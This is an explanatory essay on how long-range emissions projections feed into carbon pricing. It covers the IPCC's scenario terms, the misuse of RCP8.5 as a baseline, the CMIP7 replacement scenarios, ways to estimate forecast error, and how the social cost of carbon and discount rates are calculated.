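# Long-Range Forecasts in Policy: From Emissions Projections to Carbon Prices, and the Costs of Acting Early

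## From a distant projection to a rule in force

Long-range forecasting in public policy means setting taxes, limits and standards now based on calculations that run decades or centuries ahead. Governments use it to plan pensions, power stations and sea walls, and on the largest scale to address climate change. A leading climate policy is the carbon price, which charges emitters for each tonne of greenhouse gas they release. According to the World Bank's *direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), governments now run 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of global emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. Firms pay these charges today, while much of the harm that governments hope to prevent would occur in the second half of the century or later.

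### Forecast, projection, scenario and baseline

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, whether or not they are likely. A scenario is an internally consistent set of such assumptions, usually without a probability. A baseline is the path analysts expect without the policy under study, and they measure the policy's effect against it.

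The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the words in much the same way. Its *Annex I* glossary (2022) notes that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, reprints IPCC wording that defines a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve and a projection as the simulated response to a scenario.

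Of the four terms, "baseline" is the most ambiguous. Pielke and Ritchie (2021) recount in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* that the first IPCC report, in 1990, adopted the phrase "business as usual" for the direction in which the world was already heading, which is close to a forecast. The IPCC (2014) later described baselines as "counterfactual constructions" and denied that they were predictions. Readers of the same chart can therefore take its baseline curve as either an expectation or only a point of comparison.

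Researchers published the emissions scenario known as RCP8.5 in 2011. In it, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. The researchers chose it to represent about the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines then available, and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to it, according to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. Many scientists and journalists nonetheless presented it as business as usual.

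Current policies imply about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. An adviser who treats RCP8.5 as the forecast for a world without climate policy and cheaper clean technology would report that the two have lowered expected warming by 1.7°C. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, instead uses the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, and finds a reduction of roughly 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 therefore more than doubles the apparent reduction, and with it the apparent return on every tax and subsidy that contributed. The 0.7°C estimate may be slightly low, since some of the baselines in the average already include a few years of falling clean-energy costs.

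Policymakers can also err by discarding an unlikely scenario. Detlef van Vuuren, the Dutch researcher who led the design of the scenarios that replace RCP8.5, told the Associated Press (2026) that a low-probability, high-risk case helps governments prepare, citing flooding in the Netherlands. An engineer designing a sea wall has good reason to look at the 90th percentile, while an economist estimating what a tax achieved needs a scenario nearer the middle of the range.

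The confusion has persisted beyond RCP8.5. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, reported that President Trump had again claimed that a United Nations group had withdrawn earlier climate science, when independent scientists had only proposed updated scenarios. People on the other side of the argument make mistakes too. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, objected to a *New York Times* article, co-written by Hausfather, that called the new scenarios "forecasts".

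Specialists also disagree about the words. *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (Bray 2013) describes surveys of climate scientists in which 29% of respondents in 2008 and 28% in 2013 associated "projection" with probable outcomes, contrary to IPCC usage. In the comments below the article, the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr., whose son wrote *Fool Us Once*, rejected any distinction between predictions and projections and called projections "what if" predictions. Hans von Storch, Bray's co-author on the first survey, replied that the distinction between possible and probable outcomes is worth keeping. Pielke Sr. is right about part of the calculation. Once someone specifies the emissions, later measurements can contradict a climate model's output. But the emissions themselves are an assumption, which becomes a forecast only when someone vouches for it. Under a similar rule in the World Bank's climate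 glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely".

### Why the decision comes before the outcome

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so warming depends mainly on total emissions over time and much less on any one year's amount. Temperatures keep rising as long as net emissions stay above zero. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) analysed seven scenarios when their data came out in September. Under the Medium scenario, which holds policies at their 2025 level, the world emits about 2,810 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. Under the Low scenario, which aims to keep warming below 2°C, the net total is about 670 billion. At Medium's average pace of some 37 billion tonnes a year, the world would reach Low's total by about 2042. After that, getting back to Low's total would mean removing every additional tonne from the air.

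Equipment adds to the delay because a coal-fired power station can run for forty years or more. One that opens in 2027 may still burn coal in the late 2060s, and a legislature that waits until 2045 to act must either close it early or accept its emissions. Legislation also takes time. The European Commission published its consultation paper on emissions trading in 2000, the European Union adopted the law in 2003, and trading began in 2005.

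The evidence is also slow to arrive. In the previous round of scenarios, about five years passed between the first emissions data and the last climate model runs. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the underlying projections were "somewhat outdated" by then, because several of the projected years had already passed.

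Early action still has costs, because a firm that scraps a working plant to avert a danger that never comes cannot get the plant back.

### The route, and who does each part

Between a guess about the world's population in 2100 and a charge on a cement works lie six steps.

1. Demographers and economists write down assumptions about population, income and technology. Climate researchers mostly use five standard storylines, the shared socioeconomic pathways.
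2. Modelling teams feed the assumptions into integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy use, emissions and climate, and obtain an emissions path.
3. Climate modelling groups calculate the warming that follows from the path, and economists estimate the resulting losses.
4. Governments turn these results into a price, a cap or a standard. Advisory bodies, such as Britain's Climate Change Committee, recommend a level. Finance ministries usually design the taxes, regulators write the standards and run the permit markets, and legislatures vote.
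5. Companies decide what to build, retrofit, close or move.
6. Regulators measure emissions, and governments keep the rule or revise it.

At the fourth step, officials can price the damage from emissions using the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Alternatively, they can choose an emissions target and work out what price or cap would meet it.

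When someone challenges an agency's decision in court, the court can review the agency's choice of projection. President Trump's order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025) describes a case outside climate policy. The National Marine Fisheries Service had based an opinion on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the opinion because the search for the worst case had skewed the agency's handling of the evidence.

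Revision at the sixth step can follow an adjustment rule, which sets in advance how a tax or cap will change when a measurement reaches a stated level. It can also follow an election or a shift in opinion. Canada dropped its federal fuel charge in April 2025 after long political opposition, and this was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

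### Taxes, trading systems and standards

Under a carbon tax, the government fixes the price of emissions and lets firms decide how much to emit, so nobody knows the total in advance. With a tax of $50 a tonne, a factory that can cut a tonne for $30 will cut it, and a factory that would have to spend $80 will pay the tax.

In an emissions trading system, the government caps total emissions, issues permits for that many tonnes, and requires each firm to hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Firms can buy and sell permits, so a factory that can cut a tonne for $30 will do so and sell its spare permit to one that would have to spend $80, and this trading sets the price. Such systems now produce over 70% of carbon pricing revenue, according to H2 Bulletin.

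A performance standard limits emissions per unit, such as grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre driven by a new car. It does not charge for emissions within the limit, and it does not fix total emissions, which still depend on how many cars people buy and how far they drive them.

The term "carbon price" covers both a tax rate and a permit price. According to the IPCC, many models also use it as a proxy for the overall level of effort. A modelled price of $200 a tonne may therefore represent a mixture of taxes, standards and subsidies, and a finance ministry should not assume it is a tax rate.

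### Risk and deep uncertainty

In economics, risk means that people agree on the probabilities. A car insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash, but it can estimate the crash rate from years of claims, and its competitors would accept that estimate. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them. The IPCC uses "risk" more broadly, for any potential for adverse consequences, so experts may not agree on the probability of a "climate risk" in its reports.

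A single projection of warming can involve both risk and uncertainty. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather gives 2.9°C in 2100, with a range of 2.2 to 3.9°C that should contain the result nine times in ten. The range comes from 841 versions of a simple climate model, which its developers tuned to the IPCC's assessment of how strongly the climate responds. That is fairly close to risk. But the range covers only the climate's response to Medium's emissions, not the chance that the world will follow Medium. A reader who takes it as the likely range for actual warming in 2100 has again mistaken a projection for a forecast.

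Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios, decline to say how likely the emissions themselves are. They acknowledge that other researchers have put probabilities on future emissions, but they regard the judgements involved as "not widely shared across the community". They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is more than negligible, and they call plausibility subjective.

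In *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, President Trump directed federal agencies to be open about how likely their scenarios are and to document how uncertainty propagates through their models. This is a reasonable remedy for the misuse of RCP8.5. But researchers have not agreed on how likely the scenarios are, so an agency must either make its own estimate and defend it or state that no agreed figure exists.

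Another response is to rely less on probabilities. The Economics Observatory, a British website where researchers explain policy questions, notes that many insurers became insolvent after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, largely because they had underestimated the danger. It recommends looking for policies that perform well across many scenarios, and Brookings' *Why climate policy scenarios are important, how to use them* likewise warns against seeking the policy that is optimal in one particular model.

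### How errors enter and compound

Emissions from energy are, by definition, the product of four quantities:

emissions = population × income per person × energy used per unit of income × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Analysts call this the Kaya identity, after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya. Because the terms are multiplied together, errors in them compound. If each term is 10% too high, projected emissions are 46% too high. Errors also compound over time. Overestimating yearly growth by half a percentage point makes the projected economy about 45% too large after 75 years.

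Errors in a projection can also offset each other. When researchers updated the standard storylines in 2024, they added about a billion people to the middle one for 2100 but left total income almost unchanged, so income per person fell by roughly a tenth. But this is hard to count on when all the storylines share the same questionable assumptions. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) lists three: population grows independently of economic circumstances, poorer countries' incomes catch up with richer ones', and there are no wars.

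The larger error in the old high-end scenarios was in their assumptions about technology. In SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, the world emits around 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100. In the new High scenario, which its designers made as high as they judged plausible, it emits 55 billion. Van Vuuren and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

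Converting emissions into warming then adds further uncertainty. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) compares results from two established climate models, with sensitivities of 5.3°C and 2.5°C, on the same emissions scenarios. Among the new scenarios, the central estimates of warming in 2100 for High and Medium differ by only 0.4°C, while the range within Medium alone spans 1.7°C. Even on a lower emissions path, warming could pass 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than the best estimate or natural carbon stores release more than expected, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*.

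The new scenarios also leave out the damage that warming would do to farming, energy use and growth. Van Vuuren and colleagues have a sound reason for this. Other researchers use the scenarios to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. But it is odd to project a world 3.3°C warmer with an economy unaffected by the heat, and the omission matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

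Converting warming into money widens the range further. If damage rises with the square of warming, a common simplification, the top of Medium's range implies about three times the damage of the bottom. The discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts scale down future losses to compare them with present ones, widens it again. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $138 today at 2% and as $20 at 4%. Together, the two make the highest estimate about twenty times the lowest, even with emissions held fixed. Unsurprisingly, Brookings reports that published estimates of the social cost of carbon run from below zero to thousands of dollars a tonne.

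Errors at the later steps differ because people react to the policy. An official may set the right price and still get the wrong result if companies doubt that the next government will keep it and let that doubt shape what they build. Regulators also can't fully measure the policy's effect afterwards. They can count the tonnes that firms emitted, but they have to compare that count with a baseline, an estimate of what firms would have emitted without the policy. When emissions come in below the projection, the policy may have worked, or the baseline may have been too high. Both were true for RCP8.5, and Hausfather and colleagues consider it impossible to say precisely how much each contributed.

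## Choosing an emissions projection and checking its reliability

A government that needs an emissions baseline usually adopts a published scenario or a probabilistic projection rather than building its own. Both types start from the same arithmetic.

### Building an emissions path

With round numbers close to today's, the Kaya identity gives:

8 billion people × $20,000 per person × 4 megajoules per dollar × 60 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule ≈ 38 billion tonnes a year

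To turn this into a projection, an analyst chooses a growth rate for each term. Suppose population grows by 0.3% a year and income per person by 1.5%, while energy per dollar falls by 1.5% and carbon per unit of energy by 0.5%. After 75 years the world emits about 32 billion tonnes a year, close to the 34 billion in the new Medium scenario. The figure is 47 billion if carbon per unit of energy does not fall at all, and 10 billion if it falls by 2% a year. A difference of two percentage points in one growth rate makes emissions at the end of the century more than four times as high.

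The terms can also offset each other. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* reproduces the early targets for a set of scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. The A2 storyline had 15.1 billion people in 2100 with an average income of about $17,000, while A1B had 7.1 billion people with an average income of about $75,000. A2 had half the energy use of A1B. The modellers also found that changing only the assumptions about fuels and technology, with population and income fixed, produced as wide a range of emissions as very different populations and economies did.

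An analyst working by hand can set each growth rate separately, but in a real economy the four terms are linked, and integrated assessment models include those links. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model of this kind. Population grows towards a ceiling at a pace that depends on income. Labour, capital and productivity determine economic output. Four groups of technologies supply the energy: a pre-industrial group, then coal, then oil and gas, then renewables with nuclear power. Each newer group displaces the older ones along an S-shaped curve. The study discards any run that burns more coal, oil or gas than the ground is thought to hold, so in the remaining runs an economy that stays dependent on scarce fuel grows more slowly.

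Larger models divide the world into regions, choose among many fuels by cost and track land use. A carbon price in these models makes coal more expensive and shifts the mix of fuels. Because of this added detail, the results depend on the model as well as the scenario. In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published written descriptions of the new scenarios with provisional emissions curves, which modelling teams later replaced with full model runs. Pielke (2026) compared the two versions in *The Retreat Continues*. The storylines were the same, but fossil emissions to 2100 fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in the High scenario and from 3,098 to 2,528 billion in Medium. Each of the seven final scenarios also comes from a different model, so the gap between any two may be partly due to the models.

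An error in one term can also matter less than it seems, because a linked error in another term may offset it. Nearly all the models behind the 2000 scenarios compared national incomes at market exchange rates, which exaggerate the gap between rich and poor countries because prices are lower in poor ones. The models therefore overstated how fast poor countries would grow as they caught up, and two critics argued that they overstated emissions as a result. But market exchange rates also make poor countries appear to use more energy per dollar than they do, so the models overstated how far energy use per dollar would fall. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program judged the two errors likely to be similar in size, which would leave projected emissions almost unaffected.

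### Whether to attach probabilities

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) presents 40 scenarios without ranking them, and states that there is "no single most likely, 'central', or 'best-guess' scenario". The climatologist Stephen Schneider was among those who objected. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises their argument that if experts do not supply probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques specialists use to control known biases in judgement. Critics added that the scenario teams must already have judged which numbers were likely when they chose them, and that keeping those judgements private withheld useful information.

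Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, defended the decision not to assign them probabilities. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. They also argued that each storyline combines many assumptions, so giving it a probability would require estimating how likely every combination of population, income and technology is, including how each depends on the others. They thought there were so many combinations that any resulting figures would be spurious.

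Schneider's side was right that users would assign their own probabilities. Some analysts treated every scenario as equally likely, and others counted how many of the 40 fell within a given range. Counting is a poor method here because 26 of the scenarios were attempts to replicate another team's population, income and energy figures, so the count partly measures how many teams repeated the same exercise.

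Nakicenovic later joined a different argument, about whether the probabilities would help anyone. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, accept that researchers can estimate a probability distribution for climate sensitivity from temperature records. They doubt that the same approach works for economies, because the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. They also expect politicians to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their existing priorities. They propose starting with the available policies and asking how likely a bad outcome would have to be before a different policy became the better choice.

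The U.S. Climate Change Science Program took a position between the two camps. It held that the probability of an entire storyline is hard to make sense of, but that one can sensibly ask how likely emissions are to exceed a given level. This answers the objection about combinations, since total emissions are a single quantity, but not the objection from Lempert and colleagues, because experts may still disagree about that quantity. For some purposes, though, an official cannot avoid weighting the outcomes. Pricing future damage using only the middle scenario, for example, gives that scenario a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

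Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, produced the best-known set of projections with explicit weights, which Kevin Rennert and colleagues published in 2022. The projections run to 2300. The team projected population with a statistical model that extends the United Nations' country projections. They projected income by combining a second statistical model, fitted to long national records, with a survey of experts on economic growth. They also asked experts for ranges of future emissions and how those ranges would shift if the economy grew faster or slower. They then drew repeatedly from all three to produce thousands of possible paths, each with its own population, income and emissions.

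The experts included the climate policies they expected future governments to adopt, so the result is a forecast rather than a no-policy baseline. It suits an analyst who wants to know what one more tonne of emissions will do in the world that is likely to exist, but not one who wants to know what climate policy achieves, because the projection already includes the expected policy. The projections for later centuries also rest almost entirely on judgement, and there is no record of earlier 275-year forecasts to test them against.

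Srikrishnan and colleagues tried to exclude new policy from their projection. They fitted their model to data from 1820 onwards and to three surveys of expert opinion. Their median projection was 2,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted between 2020 and 2100, excluding land use, with a 90% range of 1,500 to 3,000 billion. The top of the range fell to 2,600 billion when they assumed scarce fossil fuel resources and rose to 3,400 billion when they assumed abundant ones. When they started the record in 1950, which removes earlier depressions and keeps the post-war boom, the model projected faster growth and higher emissions.

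These probabilities depend on the model's assumptions. In this model, no country can return to coal after moving away from it, which excludes some high-emissions futures. A minister given a 90% probability should ask which outcomes the modellers excluded before calculating it.

### RCP8.5 and its replacement

RCP8.5 began as a way to save time. In 2007 the IPCC wanted climate models to cover the full range of published emissions scenarios, but the teams could not write new socioeconomic storylines fast enough. As the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) recounts in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, modellers therefore started with a few concentration pathways, and the storylines came later. The "8.5" is the extra heating from greenhouse gases in 2100, in watts per square metre.

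RCP8.5's developers called it a "very high baseline emission scenario", according to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine. In their field, "baseline" meant a model run without any climate policy. Many other people now use the word for a world that keeps its existing policies. A reader who overlooked "very high" and understood "baseline" in the second sense would conclude that RCP8.5 described the world's present course.

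Researchers also had practical reasons to use RCP8.5. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural weather variability, so a study of crops or rivers is more likely to detect an effect. When the IPCC described worlds 3°C and 4°C warmer, it had to rely on runs of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, because too few other runs warmed that much. These uses were sensible, but Schmidt acknowledges that consultants and banks then treated the resulting figures as predictions. People planning adaptation also often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely one.

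The main criticism of RCP8.5 concerned coal. From 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world could recover and burn as much as the scenario required. In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters showed that International Energy Agency projections were already diverging from it. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that RCP8.5 had closely tracked recent total emissions and remained useful up to mid-century. Srikrishnan and colleagues explain that the match came from land-use change, not fossil fuels. This weakens the defence considerably, because the scenario's extreme warming late in the century depends on coal, and matching a recent total that includes deforestation is little evidence about coal use in 2080.

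Schmidt argues instead that climate models respond to emissions whatever the story behind them, and that lower emissions could cause similar warming if the climate is more sensitive. He notes that no ice-sheet model reproduced Greenland's observed rate of melting, even with RCP8.5. If a model responds too weakly, a pathway that is too hot may give a more realistic result. This is reasonable for a stress test, which is meant to find what might break, but it is a poor basis for a central estimate because nobody can check in advance that the two errors will cancel.

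In 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues declared emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible and published their replacement set. Hausfather ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, which makes the figures comparable:

| Scenario | Set | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | Old | 7,600 | 4.7 |
| SSP3-7.0 | Old | 5,140 | 3.7 |
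| High | New | 3,820 | 3.3 |
| Medium | New | 2,810 | 2.9 |
| Low | New | 670 | 1.8 |
| Very Low | New | 310 | 1.6 |
| SSP1-1.9 | Old | 110 | 1.5 |

The drop in the highest projection is new, since the highest scenarios in the three previous generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9°C in 2100. The lowest projections have risen because the most ambitious old scenarios assumed that emissions would fall quickly from 2020, which did not happen. *New Global Climate Scenarios*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency where van Vuuren works, warns that temperatures in the High scenario keep rising after 2100. By about 2150, they reach the level that the old top scenario reached in 2100.

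The drop from 4.7 to 3.3°C does not measure progress, because both figures describe bad cases. Hausfather estimates that even the gap of roughly 1.7°C between SSP5-8.5 and current policies includes only about 0.7°C of real progress. The other 1.0°C, or nearly 60%, comes from comparing the present with an outcome that was never likely. The new storyline for the highest scenario explains little of the drop. SSP5-8.5 described a rich world that runs on fossil fuels, and High describes a divided and poorer one, but the modelling teams found that the two storylines produced similar emissions.

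The new set contains no scenario without climate policy, so an analyst looking for a baseline has to choose among scenarios built for other purposes. High assumes that governments dismantle existing policies, and its designers say it is not business as usual. They also say that Medium, which freezes policy at its 2025 level, is not a "most likely" scenario. Pielke proposes using the range from Medium-to-Low up to Medium, about 2.3 to 3.0°C of warming, as the equivalent of a baseline, and notes that Medium already lies above other published projections of current policy. His range may well be a better forecast. However, Medium-to-Low assumes that governments tighten their policies after 2040, so it already includes some of the emissions cuts that a new tax might produce. Medium is therefore a better baseline for measuring the tax's effect, even if nobody expects policy to stay the same for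 75 years.

### How well long-range forecasts have done

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that little could be learned from the old ones. Many were too vague. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them no longer existed or disagreed with each other. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, and hardly anyone had recorded what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted at the time. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to take care. Even where one method had done better than another, the studies could not show why. Muehlhauser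 also doubted how far their results would apply to his foundation's questions.

Emissions scenarios avoid some of these problems because they give figures in tonnes, which can be compared with the estimates of actual emissions that national agencies and researchers publish every year. But a scenario without a probability cannot be well or badly calibrated. If emissions in 2040 fall outside the whole published range, the modellers can fairly say they never claimed emissions would stay within it, and van Vuuren and colleagues do warn that the future may lie outside their range. Modellers who give no probabilities therefore get no feedback on how well they judge them, a drawback of the IPCC's approach that its defenders tend to pass over.

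*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores some of the few long-range forecasts that carry probabilities. Specialists and generalists made these forecasts in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose subjects that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even over shorter periods.

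Officials therefore have no single rule for how far ahead experts can see. Knowledge still helped after decades on some questions but never helped on others. The lesson for emissions is only indirect, since these were yes-or-no questions about rare events. Population probably resembles the questions where knowledge helped, because most of the people who will be adults in 2045 are already alive. The price of solar panels has been much harder to foresee. Population may be the easiest term to forecast, but Srikrishnan and colleagues estimate that it contributes little to the uncertainty in total emissions, most of which comes from economic growth and technology.

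The same researchers tested their model by giving it data only up to 1899 and having it project the next 120 years. It somewhat underestimated economic growth after 2000 and missed the surge in emissions that began around then. Its error bands after 1950 were also much wider than they needed to be. In a second test, they repeatedly held back forty years of data and checked whether the true values fell inside the model's 90% ranges. The true emissions values did so 93% of the time. That is a good result, but the model could use data from after the missing years, which isn't possible in a real forecast.

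PBL reports that emissions in recent years have largely followed the IPCC's medium scenario. The middle of the range has so far been more accurate than either end. But scenarios in a set start from the same recent history and separate slowly, so ten or fifteen years of data provide little evidence about which will be accurate in 2100.

### An error band from past misses

Projection errors are best measured at an organisation that has made the same projection many times. The US Energy Information Administration publishes projections of fuel use, prices and emissions in its *Annual Energy Outlook*, as well as retrospective reviews that compare its old projections with what happened. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, note that actual values have sometimes differed from the projections by several hundred percent. They tested ways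 of using past errors to calculate ranges for new projections. A bell curve fitted to the errors performed comparatively well across many quantities, and better than the high and low scenarios the agency published alongside its central case.

Suppose an agency has made eight projections of national emissions ten years ahead, and actual emissions differed from the projections by −18, −12, −9, −5, −3, +1, +4 and +10%. The average difference is −4%, so the agency has tended to overestimate emissions. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the differences scatter around that average, is about 9%.

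The agency now projects emissions of 1,000 million tonnes in ten years' time. Correcting for its usual bias gives a central estimate of 960 million. In a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the centre, which gives a range of about 810 to 1,110 million tonnes. With only eight past misses, the average and scatter of these misses are uncertain, and the standard correction for small samples widens the range to roughly 780 to 1,140 million.

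Even this range is probably too narrow. If the agency made its projections in consecutive years, the ten-year periods overlap, and one recession could cause several of the errors. Eight such errors may provide no more information than two or three independent ones. The bias correction is also risky, because the agency may have already fixed the fault that caused the bias.

The method cannot be used for the horizons that matter most for climate policy. Past ten-year forecast errors can inform a band for 2035, but no energy agency has the record of 75-year errors that a band for 2100 would need. An official can still use the ten-year record to check a model. If the model's stated range for the next ten years is narrower than the agency's past errors, its range for 2100 is probably too narrow as well.

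### When a projection changes its own outcome

All these tests compare a projection with what happened. For a baseline, that comparison can mislead, because governments may act on the projection and so prevent the outcome it described. The miss then has two parts:

actual − projected = (emissions without the policy − projected) + (actual − emissions without the policy)

The gap between projected and measured emissions combines the forecaster's error with the effect of the policy. Suppose a ministry projects 100 million tonnes, introduces a carbon tax and later measures 80 million. If emissions would have been 90 million without the tax, the forecaster was 10 million too high and the tax cut 10 million. If they would have been 105 million, the forecaster was 5 million too low and the tax cut 25 million. The ministry can't tell from its measurements which case is true, because nobody can observe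 what emissions would have been without the tax.

A forecast can also come true because of a policy. A 1977 forecast, which Muehlhauser lists among those precise enough to judge, predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars averaged about 28 that year, although all cars on the road averaged about 22. The forecast was accurate for new cars largely because Congress had passed a law in 1975 requiring manufacturers to reach an average of 27.5 for new cars by 1985.

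Error bands have the same problem. The Energy Information Administration's central case generally assumes that current laws stay in place, so its past errors include the effects of laws that Congress and the states passed later. A band built from those errors allows for a typical amount of unexpected policy. That suits a power company forecasting its electricity sales, but it is wrong for a ministry that needs a no-policy baseline, because the bias correction would subtract some policy effects before the ministry began to measure them.

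Evaluators have three partial remedies. They can check the parts of a projection that a carbon tax barely affects, such as population. They can also rerun the old model with the actual population, economic growth and policies. Most of the remaining error then comes from the model itself. Or they can compare the country with similar ones that had no tax. This last method works less well for large policies, because subsidies in one country can make solar panels cheaper everywhere and leave no unaffected country for comparison.

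Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider human responses of this kind largely impossible to predict. They see more promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which state how likely an outcome is if certain assumptions hold. A forecaster could publish one range for emissions if the tax passes and another if it does not. Once the legislature had voted, an evaluator could score the range whose condition was met. The other range, which would be the baseline if the tax passed, would remain untested.

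## Setting a carbon price from projected damage

Once officials have chosen an emissions projection, they can estimate how much harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Governments can use this figure, the social cost of carbon, as a tax rate, but they have more often used it to evaluate other regulations. US agencies multiply the tonnes a proposed standard would avoid by the social cost per tonne, then compare the result with the standard's cost. They have done this for more than 60 major regulations, including standards for appliances, vehicles and power stations.

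### Adding one tonne

Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, describe the calculation. Modellers run an integrated assessment model twice. The first run produces a path of emissions and warming, and a damage function turns the warming into economic losses for each year. The second run is identical except for a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one year. The modellers take the difference in damage between the runs in each later year, discount it back to the year of the pulse, add up the results and divide by the number of tonnes in the pulse. For a single tonne and a constant discount rate:

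social cost of carbon = Σ (damage in year t with the extra tonne − damage in year t without it) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the number of years since the emission, r is the discount rate, and Σ means "add up over all years". Recent models run to the year 2300.

Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, warming has reached 2°C, and damage as a share of output is 0.5% times the square of the warming in °C. Damage is then 2% of output, or $2 trillion a year. The IPCC's best estimate is that 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add about 0.45°C, so emitting one billion more tonnes adds 0.00045°C. That raises damage by about $0.9 billion a year, or 90 cents a year for each extra tonne.

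The extra warming lasts for centuries, so the 90 cents recurs every year. If it also grows by 1% a year along with the economy, the whole stream is worth about $90 at a discount rate of 2% and $45 at 3%.

Researchers build damage functions in two main ways. One is to estimate each type of loss, such as deaths from heat or lower crop yields, and add up the estimates. This leaves out any loss that nobody has measured yet. The other is to measure how national income has responded to temperature in the past. This covers many market losses at once but misses harm that national income doesn't include, such as most of the value people place on staying alive.

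### Discounting distant damage

Because the damage from a tonne is spread over centuries, the discount rate has a very large effect on the carbon price. A $1,000 loss a century from now counts as $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. At 7%, almost nothing that happens after 2100 can affect a decision. In 2003 the White House budget office told agencies to use 3% and 7% in their analyses, but in 2015 it acknowledged that 7% was not appropriate for effects that span generations.

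Economists often derive the rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = ρ + η × g

The first term, ρ, is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing simply because it comes later. In the second term, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 0.2%, η is 1.2 and growth is 1.5%, the discount rate is 2%. Most of that comes from growth, because a dollar lost in 2125 will hurt less than a dollar spent now if people are much richer by then.

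Economists have long disagreed about how to choose ρ and η. Some treat them as ethical judgements and set ρ close to zero, because they see no reason to give less weight to the suffering of people born later. Others choose values that reproduce the interest rates people accept in markets. Those rates reflect how people trade off their own present and future, but people not yet born take no part in those markets.

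Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate for distant years. If ρ and η stay the same and growth over the next century is equally likely to average 0.5% or 2.5%, the formula gives a rate of 0.8% in the slow case and 3.2% in the fast one, for an average of 2%. But $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth $451 today in the slow case and $43 in the fast one. The average of those values is $247, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.4%. For damage ten years away, the equivalent rate is 1.9%. The slow case has more weight in the average at longer horizons because discounting in the fast case removes nearly all the value.

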